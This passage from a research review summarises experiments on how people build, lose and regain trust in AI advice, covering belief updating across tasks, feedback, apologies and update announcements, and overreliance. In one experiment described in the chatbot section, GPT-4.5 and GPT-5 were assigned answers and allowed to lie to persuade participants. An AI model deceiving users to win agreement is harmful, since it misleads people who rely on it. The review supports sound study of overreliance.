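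It doesn't seem to have helped much even here. If the AI was right as often on the unfamiliar items as it was overall, participants would have made 60% of their decisions correctly by always agreeing with it, and 80% by agreeing in the two good phases and disagreeing in the bad one. They got just under 50% right. They may have reacted too strongly to the last item and too little to the run as a whole, since naming one circle correctly is only weak evidence that the AI will name a lizard correctly.

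The bad phase lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Before the last phase, four of the five groups saw a message from the AI, which was an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that its model had been updated. The fifth group saw no message.

The update announcement worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did in both tasks, and above its level before the errors. An apology came next, but in the reported comparisons it was significantly better only than a denial. Promises had little effect, and denials worked worst. Without a message, better accuracy only partly restored trust.

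All five groups saw the same accuracy in the last phase, so the differences in trust came from the messages. The AI was back at its initial 80% accuracy, yet people who had read about an update trusted it more than they had at first, an increase that its accuracy didn't justify. A harder test would be an AI that announces an update and keeps making mistakes, which none of the groups saw.

### Three sessions in a week

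Pareek and colleagues' participants gained trust, lost it and regained it in a median of 14 minutes. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, ran their study over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, people searched twice for the one house out of twelve that met a client's requirements, such as a maximum rent and a nearby supermarket. They could look through the houses themselves or click a button to get the system's suggestion. Within a session, the system was either always right or always wrong. The 201 people who completed all three sessions each had one of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions.

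For comparison, the second column of the table gives the calculated average trust, over the three sessions, of a fair observer like the one in the insect example, whose trust always matches the system's record.

| Advice in the three sessions | Fair observer's average trust | Asked for the suggestion | Submitted it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, wrong, wrong** | 0% | 42% | 12% |
| **Wrong, wrong, right** | 11% | 61% | 26% |
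| **Wrong, right, wrong** | 28% | 65% | 24% |
| **Right, wrong, wrong** | 61% | 67% | 34% |
| **Wrong, right, right** | 39% | 58% | 47% |
| **Right, wrong, right** | 72% | 65% | 56% |
| **Right, right, wrong** | 89% | 73% | 41% |
| **Right, right, right** | 100% | 73% | 67% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. People whose only good session came first reported significantly higher average trust than those whose only good session came last. But as in the insect experiment, the order alone could explain much of this difference. The fair observer's average would be 61% with the good session first and 11% with it last.

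Across the groups with two good sessions, the fair observer's average would range from 39% to 89% depending on the order of the sessions, but the real averages did not differ significantly. These people seem to have given the latest session more weight than the whole record justified. When a bad session came before two good ones, trust rose after each good one. The researchers suggest that people were responding to a system that appeared to be improving.

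People usually submitted a suggestion they had opened if it was right (62% of the time) and rarely did if it was wrong (15%). Checking was easy in this task, as it was with the drawn paths in the mazes, because anyone could click on the suggested house and compare it with the requirements.

Good experience may have made people check less at first. In the second session, people who had received correct advice in the first submitted between 30% and 44% of the wrong suggestions they opened, compared with at most 20% for people whose first session had been bad. But after two good sessions, people submitted only 11% of the wrong suggestions in the third. Each percentage comes from about 10 to 20 people, so the higher rates in the second session could be due to chance.

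People were willing to try the system again after bad advice, unless the advice never improved. In the group that got only wrong advice, the share who opened the suggestion fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last. In the group that got right advice after two bad sessions, 63% still opened the suggestion, and about 70% of those submitted it. The trust ratings leave out 26 people who never used the system and may have been the most sceptical.

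### Drivers and uncertain earnings

Users can't always tell whether advice was right, even afterwards. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 drivers who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The drivers told a scheduling tool when they were available and how much they wanted to work or earn. The tool estimated what they would earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to drive.

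Earnings vary with demand, so even a good estimate of the average can be too high in about half of all weeks. A driver who expected $200 and made $170 may blame the tool. The researchers therefore compared four displays. One gave average earnings for the week, and another broke them down by day. A third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles. The last gave the same range in more cautious words, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average".

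Drivers' trust in the tool and their willingness to plan with it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were. Ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. A range might have shown the driver who made $170 that such weeks were to be expected. More detailed estimates and cautious wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. They were wise to do so only if the recommended hours paid better than the ones they would have chosen, however accurate the estimates seemed.

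### Weeks, months and years

Kahr's 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, adds a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, during which the AI's performance changed. Early experiences could anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. Across the studies in the thesis, people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, but Kahr notes that this recovery of trust is not always appropriate. In a Munich thesis, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people were especially prone to overreliance in difficult decisions and after repeated use of an AI, and that explanations showing which features mattered did not solve the problem.

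Trust can also grow without much evidence that it should. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition of the experiment rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found signs that they were drifting towards overreliance on complex technical tasks, where their ability to check the answers had not kept pace. Neither result is based on how often people followed right or wrong advice, so both are better read as signs of possible overreliance than as measurements of it.

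Long use of an AI may also change how well people reason without it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that even studies with repeated sessions examine whether people rely on an AI appropriately, not whether they keep their ability to reason without it. It cites a study in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. If someone's judgement weakens over months, they will find it harder to spot the AI's errors, even if the AI is as accurate as before.

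*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, the longest experience in the studies covered here. They readily pointed out the system's flaws but had still come to trust it. Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered that trust because the experts found it harder to understand and control. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, a single announced update restored trust within minutes, but for people who have spent years learning where a system goes wrong, each update may make some of that knowledge out of date.

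The expert planners also overrode decisions they knew to be correct, in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. This would be underreliance by most of the scores used in experiments, although the planners may have been considering something the system left out.

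## One assistant used for three tasks

In the experiment on prison sentences, people got advice from one AI on one kind of case. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an essay and then plan a holiday has to judge the same system on two tasks, and it may be much better at one than the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy change as they move between tasks. Participants were given no explanations, so they could learn about the AI only from its record.

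The 240 participants, recruited online, each made ten decisions per task, or 7,200 decisions across the three tasks. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about images. The AI gave scripted answers, which were right for 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the image questions. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

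For each decision, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered themselves. So people who distrusted the AI still saw it succeed, unlike in the loop that Lee and See describe. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time, and how confident they were in their own ability to do the task.

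The wording of the choice suggests that people made it without seeing the AI's answer, so they would have been deciding whether to rely on the system in general rather than on one piece of advice. However, *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis by the same researchers, describes participants as seeing the answer first. The difference matters most for grammar, where only two answers were possible, because someone who saw the AI's answers could have learned to choose the opposite answer and been right 70% of the time.

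### An ideal learner

To judge how well people learned, Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone starts with a belief *p*₀ about the AI's accuracy and holds it as firmly as if it rested on *S* past cases. After *c* successes and *f* failures, they should believe that its accuracy is

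(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

The formula adds the real cases to the imaginary ones. With *p*₀ = 0.80 and *S* = 10, the person starts as if they had already seen eight successes and two failures. After five more successes and five more failures, their belief should be 13/20, or 0.65. A person who moves only half as far stops near 0.725. With a firmer starting belief, such as *S* = 90, the same ten cases should lower the belief only to 0.77.

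Before each task, the researchers asked people what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. They calculated *S* from the two replies. For an ideal learner, the gap between the replies is 1 ÷ (*S* + 1), so someone who replies 82% and 73% has an *S* of about 10. Someone who replies 90% and 50% has an *S* of only 1.5, and a few cases should change their mind.

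The standard is therefore partly personal. It measures people against their own forecast of how they would react to a single answer, without prescribing how open-minded they should be. Many people found these questions hard to answer consistently, and only 343 of the 720 sets of answers passed the strictest check. In some analyses, the researchers filled gaps with an assumed value of *S*, such as 10.

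An ideal learner can still be badly wrong after ten cases. The table shows the result in each task for someone who starts with *p*₀ = 0.80 and *S* = 10.

| Task | AI's real accuracy | Ideal learner's belief after ten cases | Belief of someone who moves half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | 30% | 55% | 67.5% |
| **Travel** | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| **Images** | 90% | 85% | 82.5% |

In the grammar task, this ideal learner would still overestimate the AI by 25 percentage points. Even someone who learns this well can overtrust an AI after brief use if they start with a reasonable belief and see too little evidence.

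### Learning at about half the ideal rate

The real participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula specifies. Biswas and colleagues measured this as a slope that would be 1 for the ideal learner. The slope was 0.52 when they used only the answers that passed the strictest check, and between 0.47 and 0.49 with looser checks and different assumed values of *S*.

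The formula gives every case in a task equal weight, which makes sense only if the AI's accuracy stays the same. Its accuracy did stay the same here, but people may not assume that. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested several models of learning in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, using data from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

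The best-fitting model was clear for 83% of the students. Among these students, the model that assumes a fixed accuracy fitted best for at most 9% in any of the eight experimental groups. The most successful model overall keeps two running estimates, one that changes slowly and one that reacts strongly to the latest results, and switches to the fast one when they differ a lot.

In seven of the eight groups, the aid's accuracy changed partway through, so it was sensible to give recent results more weight. The same would be true of a chatbot whose developer updates it every few months. Some departures from the formula may therefore come from a reasonable belief that the AI can change, although that belief would not explain why people underreacted to new evidence.

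### From one task to the next

People carried some of their belief from one task into the next. In the main analysis, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 points higher in the next. In a simpler analysis, the figure was just over 4 points.

As with the trust ratings in the experiment on prison sentences, some of this may come from people who are optimistic about AI throughout. People's starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation.

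When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But this check probably errs in the opposite direction, understating carry-over, because it uses only two starting beliefs per person, for the second and third tasks. Someone who starts the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high one too. Their third starting belief then looks low compared with their second, which lowers the estimate of carry-over.

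The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because people who did the image task just before the travel task should have been no more optimistic by nature than people who did the grammar task just before it. For every 10 points of real accuracy in the previous task, people's starting belief in the next task was 0.9 points higher. Coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task therefore raised the starting belief by about 5 points.

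That effect is small, but it fits the estimate that 3 to 4 points in every 10 carry over. Ten cases are too few for people to learn the full difference between 30% and 90%. In the table above, the person who learns at half the ideal rate finishes the image task with a belief only 15 points higher than after the grammar task. If that estimate is right, their belief at the start of the next task should be about 4.5 to 6 points higher. The starting values in this calculation are invented, but it suggests that experience carries over and that the null result from comparing people with themselves understates the carryover.

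### Whether carry-over is a mistake

Biswas and colleagues treat the three tasks as unrelated, so they count any carry-over as irrational. But the same assistant does all three, and its record on one can be evidence about its general quality. Suppose accuracy on two tasks varies equally widely across AI systems, with a correlation of *r*. In a simple linear model, an accuracy estimate 10 points higher for one task then justifies an estimate 10 × *r* points higher for the other. Carrying over 3 to 4 of those 10 points would be right if *r* were between 0.3 and 0.4, and a mistake if *r* were zero.

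Research on robots treats this kind of transfer as rational. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car, each of which either succeeded or failed at two tasks. People then rated their trust in the machine's ability to do other tasks. Seeing the robot pick up a bottle, for example, affected trust in its ability to pick up a can more than trust in its ability to find the door. Trust in the less similar tasks still changed. One of the researchers' models of this behaviour follows Bayes' rule and gives evidence from one task more weight in judging similar tasks.

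Carry-over misled people in the three-task experiment. The assistant was always less accurate on the task after the 90% one and more accurate on the task after the 30% one, so people would have done best to lower their expectations in the first case and raise them in the second. Participants could not have known this, and they did not guess which task the AI would do badly on. After adjustment for their previous belief, their average starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points.

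People may generally expect an AI's abilities to vary less across tasks than they do. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate how many questions another person or an AI would get right. Participants expected the AI to do better than other people on average, with less variation between types of question. If an AI's abilities are uneven, that expectation would lead people to rely too much on its performance in one task when judging how well it will do in another.

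A better model can give a user more wrong answers if the user carries over too much trust from one task to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes two hypothetical models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might use the weaker model only for arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. The same user might conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, in which case a third of its answers would be wrong.

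Vafa and colleagues collected almost 19,000 judgements to study how people generalise from a language model's answers. Each participant estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so they did not treat every answer as evidence about every other question. But where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

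Trust can also vary between tasks for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used one AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least, and most wanted to approve its actions, when it drafted an email. The researchers conclude that people calibrate trust for each task rather than for the agent. But a sent email is hard to take back, so a student could think the agent equally accurate at every task and still want to check the email. The result is therefore compatible with users carrying beliefs about accuracy from one task to another.

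### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Participants in the three-task experiment let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they felt confident in their own ability. According to the paper's introduction, self-confidence did not predict reliance once the analysis accounted for beliefs about the AI, but the abstract and the results tables show that it did.

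In the model that includes both factors, someone with a 50% chance of letting the AI answer would have about a 55% chance if their belief in the AI rose by 10 points, or about a 46% chance if their self-confidence rose by 10 points instead. Point for point, beliefs about the AI have only a modestly larger effect than self-confidence, though Biswas and colleagues call them the main influence.

Self-confidence also had a significant but smaller effect in a model that left out beliefs about the AI. The effect may be smaller because people who find a task easy tend to expect it to be easy for the AI too, so the two influences partly cancel out. Self-confidence had no significant effect on the first decision in each task, but that analysis used only 720 decisions, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the effect found in the full data.

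Beliefs and confidence did not fully explain people's behaviour. Among people with the same stated belief in the AI, the odds of letting it answer were about three times as high for image questions as for grammar questions. Participants may have preferred to judge sentences themselves, or the AI's poor record on grammar may have affected them in ways their ratings did not show. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the AI was always bad at grammar and good at images.

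The analyses cover only what people believed and whether they let the AI answer, so they don't show how often people relied on the AI when they should have.

### Ratings that did not change

People can average half the ideal learning rate by changing their beliefs half as much as the ideal learner each time, or by often not changing them at all. In the August 2026 reanalysis, the reported belief did not change in 67.3% of trials and changed by less than five points in 76.4%. The slope was 0.494 across all the trials analysed, but 0.949 among those where the rating changed, which is close to the ideal learner's 1.

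The researchers could not tell in advance which ratings would change, so they caution against concluding that people usually ignore feedback but learn almost perfectly when they do respond to it. As a simplified example, suppose the AI makes four errors in a row, and each one should lower the person's belief by 4 points.

| | Change in the rating after each error | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal learner** | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −16 |
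| **Moves half as far every time** | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −8 |
| **Ignores every other error and reacts fully to the rest** | 0, −4, 0, −4 | −8 |
| **Lowers their belief by 2 points every time, but changes the rating only when it is 4 points out of date** | 0, −4, 0, −4 | −8 |

The people in the last two rows give identical ratings, but the person in the last row never learns at more than half the ideal rate. Both seem to match the ideal learner whenever their ratings change, but each visible change in the last row combines two smaller ones.

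The effort of moving a slider can affect how often people revise a rating. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, asked 60 people to estimate the share of blue rings in a box as they watched a long series of draws. Some could repeat their last estimate with one click but had to drag a slider to change it, while others could change it with less effort. This difference noticeably affected how their estimates developed, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that a person's belief has stayed the same.

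People were also more likely to revise a rating when the AI's result surprised them, for example when it failed after they had rated it highly. If the revised ratings had come from typical trials, the slope across all ratings, changed and unchanged, would be about 0.327 × 0.949, or 0.31. The actual slope was higher, at 0.494, probably because the revised ratings came disproportionately from the trials that called for the largest changes.

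A slope near 1 can also result from averaging people who react too much with people who react too little. Among the ratings that changed, the typical change after a right answer differed from the typical change after a wrong one by about 19 points. For an ideal learner with *S* = 10, that difference would shrink from about 9 points on the first case to 5 on the tenth. Either these people held their starting beliefs much less firmly than that learner, or they often overreacted when they changed their ratings.

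Some participants never changed a rating in all 30 decisions, even though their ratings were inaccurate. They began and ended about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, and the results they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. The other participants also began about 30 points away, but reduced their error to 21 points by the end of a task. So most people learned something useful, though their beliefs were still far off after ten rounds of immediate feedback.

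The same person can learn in one task and not in another. A flat line best described the ratings of 42 of the 240 participants in all three tasks, and those of another 73 in only one or two. Self-confidence, knowledge of AI and general trust in automation did not predict whose ratings would stay flat.

Which remedy might help depends on why the rating did not change. If people overlook individual results, the researchers suggest showing a running summary of the AI's record. Since beliefs carry over between tasks, a separate record for each task would be more useful than one overall score. If people's beliefs have changed but their reliance has not, a summary would add little, and they may need help applying what they have learned to the next decision. The experiment tested neither remedy.

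## Chatbot advisers with and without feedback on their answers

Participants in the three-task experiment saw the correct answer after every decision, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often never find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how much this lack of feedback matters.

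### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). Participants scored 49% on average, no better than guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it had an assigned side. A typical conversation lasted just over a minute, and the participant then answered the question again.

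The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. They covered the participant's two most confident right answers and two most confident wrong answers. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none.

The last conversation tested whether a chatbot's record affected how readily people agreed with it. In the first four, a chatbot with a good record was also arguing for correct answers, so people might have agreed with it because its arguments were sound. In the last, the chatbot always argued against the participant's own answer and was right for about half of the people, whatever its record, so a difference between the groups would show the effect of the record. To make participants easier to persuade in this conversation, the first two experiments used questions on which they had little confidence, just over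 20% on average.

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. The table shows how many switched to the chatbot's answer in the last conversation.

| The chatbot's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% |
| **Right half the time** | 80% | 88% |
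| **Never right** | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, people switched significantly more often if the chatbot had always been right than if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot's record did not affect how often they switched.

Even with feedback, 61% is a high rate for a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some of these people might have changed their minds anyway because they were so unsure of their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimated this chance rate at 40% on average, and the chatbot's success rate was significantly higher. The participants given feedback rated the chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many people followed advice from a source they distrusted.

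Students without feedback also had some sense of the chatbot's quality. They said it had made fewer errors when it had always been right than when it had always been wrong, but they relied on it equally in both cases.

The chatbot was equally likely to be right on the last question in every group, so taking its record into account could not have improved anyone's answer much. In the first experiment, people switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. By the two ratios used in the hotel-review experiment, their relative AI reliance was 0.76 and their relative self-reliance only 0.18.

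### A harder test

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed in other ways. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and saw only a hint from the AI, which named an answer as correct without giving a reason.

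| Share who gave up their right answer | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, without feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, without feedback** | 19% | 16% |

Every switch in this table is overreliance. Without feedback, almost half of the students switched from a right answer they had felt nearly certain of to one suggested by a chatbot that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant.

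With feedback, 21% of people gave in to the chatbot that was never right, which was not significantly more than the roughly 3% expected by chance. But this group had only about 50 people, so the chatbot may well still have had some influence.

Feedback could also increase overreliance. Among students who had been told that the chatbot's four earlier answers were correct, 67% accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of students who had heard the same four answers without confirmation. The first group's trust was reasonable given the chatbot's record, but it didn't help them notice the error.

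### Conversations and bare hints

The third experiment also shows what the chatbot's arguments added, because the hint was advice without an explanation. Across all the groups, 42% of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. The last question covered only wrong advice, so this difference doesn't make a clear case against explanations.

The adviser also gave correct advice on some of the earlier questions. The next table covers students who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions.

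| | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | 81% | 48% |
| **Hint** | 25% | 32% |

Conversations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, but the increase was much larger for right advice. If the adviser had been right in half of the disagreements, people accepting advice at these rates would have ended up with the right answer 66.5% of the time after a conversation and 46.5% after a hint. As with the written explanations for logic questions, people had an argument in words that they could check.

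This comparison was exploratory, and different students saw the right and the wrong advice. On the first question, the rates after a conversation were much closer, at 65% for right advice and 59% for wrong. It is therefore unclear how much the arguments helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The adviser's record also affected students who saw only hints. Jones and colleagues had expected it to matter more in conversation, where a chatbot can build rapport, but their main test found no significant difference. People may simply have learned how often the adviser was right.

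### Chatbots and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Human advisers also had to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not they believed it.

Across all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the answer the person already had. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, the chatbot persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

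A good record made people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, but not a human's. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

Human advisers may have lost the benefit of their good records by explaining correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a chatbot's advice to an expert's.

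### Trust that starts high

Reliance on the chatbot was high from the start and fell when feedback revealed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved reliable. Among students in the first experiment who disagreed with the half-right chatbot, the share who switched fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For the never-right chatbot, it fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, reliance did not change systematically without feedback.

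The researchers conclude that people lose trust in chatbots rather than gain it, which may be slightly too strong. In the fourth experiment, the share persuaded by the always-right chatbot rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not a significant increase. But the chatbot was right more often in those first conversations than in the last one. A fairer comparison started from first conversations with the half-right chatbot, and the rise from 74% to 90% just reached significance. A rate that starts so high also has much more room to fall than to rise.

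### When people could resist a false argument

The never-right chatbot persuaded fewer people than the others even in the first conversation, before it had a record, probably because its arguments were for wrong answers and the students felt sure of their own. To examine this, Jones and colleagues combined 677 disagreements with chatbots from the first and last conversations of the four experiments, leaving out those in which the chatbot's record determined whether it was right. They estimated how often people would switch at different levels of confidence.

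| Confidence in own answer | Switched when the chatbot was right | Switched when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 83% | 82% |
| **90%** | 77% | 60% |

When people were unsure, true arguments were almost no more persuasive than false ones, but when people were confident, they resisted false arguments much more than true ones. Stubbornness alone would have made them resist both equally, so the confident people with right answers probably knew something that helped them see what was wrong with the false argument.

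That protection is limited, because confidence is a poor guide to knowledge. On these questions, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

Resisting a false argument also didn't make people more sceptical of the chatbot later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Research on human advisers suggests another reason, related to how the researchers chose the questions.

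### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Earlier experiments found that people can judge advisers without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events with the help of advisers. Someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed will doubt an adviser who says 1450. An adviser who only has to choose between two answers can't make such an obvious error.

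In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 participants to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers gave spoken advice, two of them right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants got feedback. The more accurate advisers had more influence, and this effect did not differ significantly between participants with and without feedback.

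Pescetelli and Yeung think that people without feedback judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, especially when they feel confident. If a person is right in a share *a* of cases and an adviser in a share *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree in a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Someone who is right 70% of the time, roughly the accuracy in this experiment, would then agree with the better advisers 62% of the time and with the worse ones 54%. The difference is small, but each participant worked with each adviser about 100 times.

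The students in the chatbot experiments could not have used this method. They had been right on two of the first four questions, so *a* was 0.5, and the formula then gives 50% agreement for every adviser. The always-right chatbot agreed with their two right answers and the never-right chatbot with their two wrong ones, so each agreed twice and disagreed twice on questions where the students felt sure. A student who judged the chatbots by agreement would have trusted them equally, even after resisting some of the false arguments.

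Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced the questions and acknowledge that this may have prevented learning. Their results show that people couldn't judge the chatbot without feedback when its agreement with them was no evidence that it was right. Users who are right more often than not, and who make different mistakes from the chatbot, might judge it better.

### When agreement misleads

Lu and Yin (2021) tested the agreement rule with an AI adviser in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then made a final choice.

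The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about. Three groups each saw a different model. All three models were right on 70% of these cases, but one agreed with most people's answers on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Nobody received feedback. The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases.

People followed a model's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, if the model had agreed with them more in the first part. They also thought that model was more accurate and understandable, although all three models were equally accurate. Judging an adviser by how often it agrees is risky because a model that shares a user's mistakes will seem better than one that could correct them.

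In a second experiment, 466 people received limited feedback. After the first 20 cases, they learned that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. They relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect.

If anything, people relied slightly less on the 80% accurate model when it had agreed with them more. Lu and Yin suggest that disagreeing with an accurate model makes people doubt themselves. The possible scores support this, since someone who agreed with the model on 10 of the 20 cases could have been right on at most 14, two fewer than the model, while someone who agreed on 16 could have been right on all 20.

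A third experiment, with 402 people and again no feedback, suggests that people's reliance on the model depends on how confident they feel as well as how often the model agrees with them. People relied on the model less when it disagreed with them on cases where they felt confident, but only if they had also felt confident on the cases where it agreed with them.

Feedback also affects whom people ask for advice. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two virtual advisers and then chose between them. Without feedback, people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other more agreeable, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one, while the choices of people without feedback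 varied widely.

People do not make full use of advice even when they get feedback. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants had to learn about their advisers from the outcome of each decision. Advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51%, but ideal use of it would have raised accuracy further.

### Limits of the chatbot experiments

The experiments used two older models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and instructed them never to change their answer. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake may express doubt or back down when a user objects, so the high rates of persuasion in these experiments may overstate the influence of such mistakes.

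The evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one US university, because everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback. Five short conversations are also weak evidence about months of use, during which people may discover some errors by themselves. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to examine the arguments closely.

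### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made everyone choose one of two answers, but outside an experiment, someone who is unsure can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the choice to decline in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They typed their answers and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions to mislead this model, and it was wrong almost every time. Several stronger models all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

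In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, people reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the 843-person experiment that repeated this rule beside every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

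| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When the AI was available, people gave wrong answers to some questions where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". They also gave fewer right answers, so some must have abandoned answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

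With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often, and got more answers right. This fits the maze experiments, in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance. But the incentive closed only a small part of the gap. Under the payment rule, the average person lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI available and about 3 cents without it.

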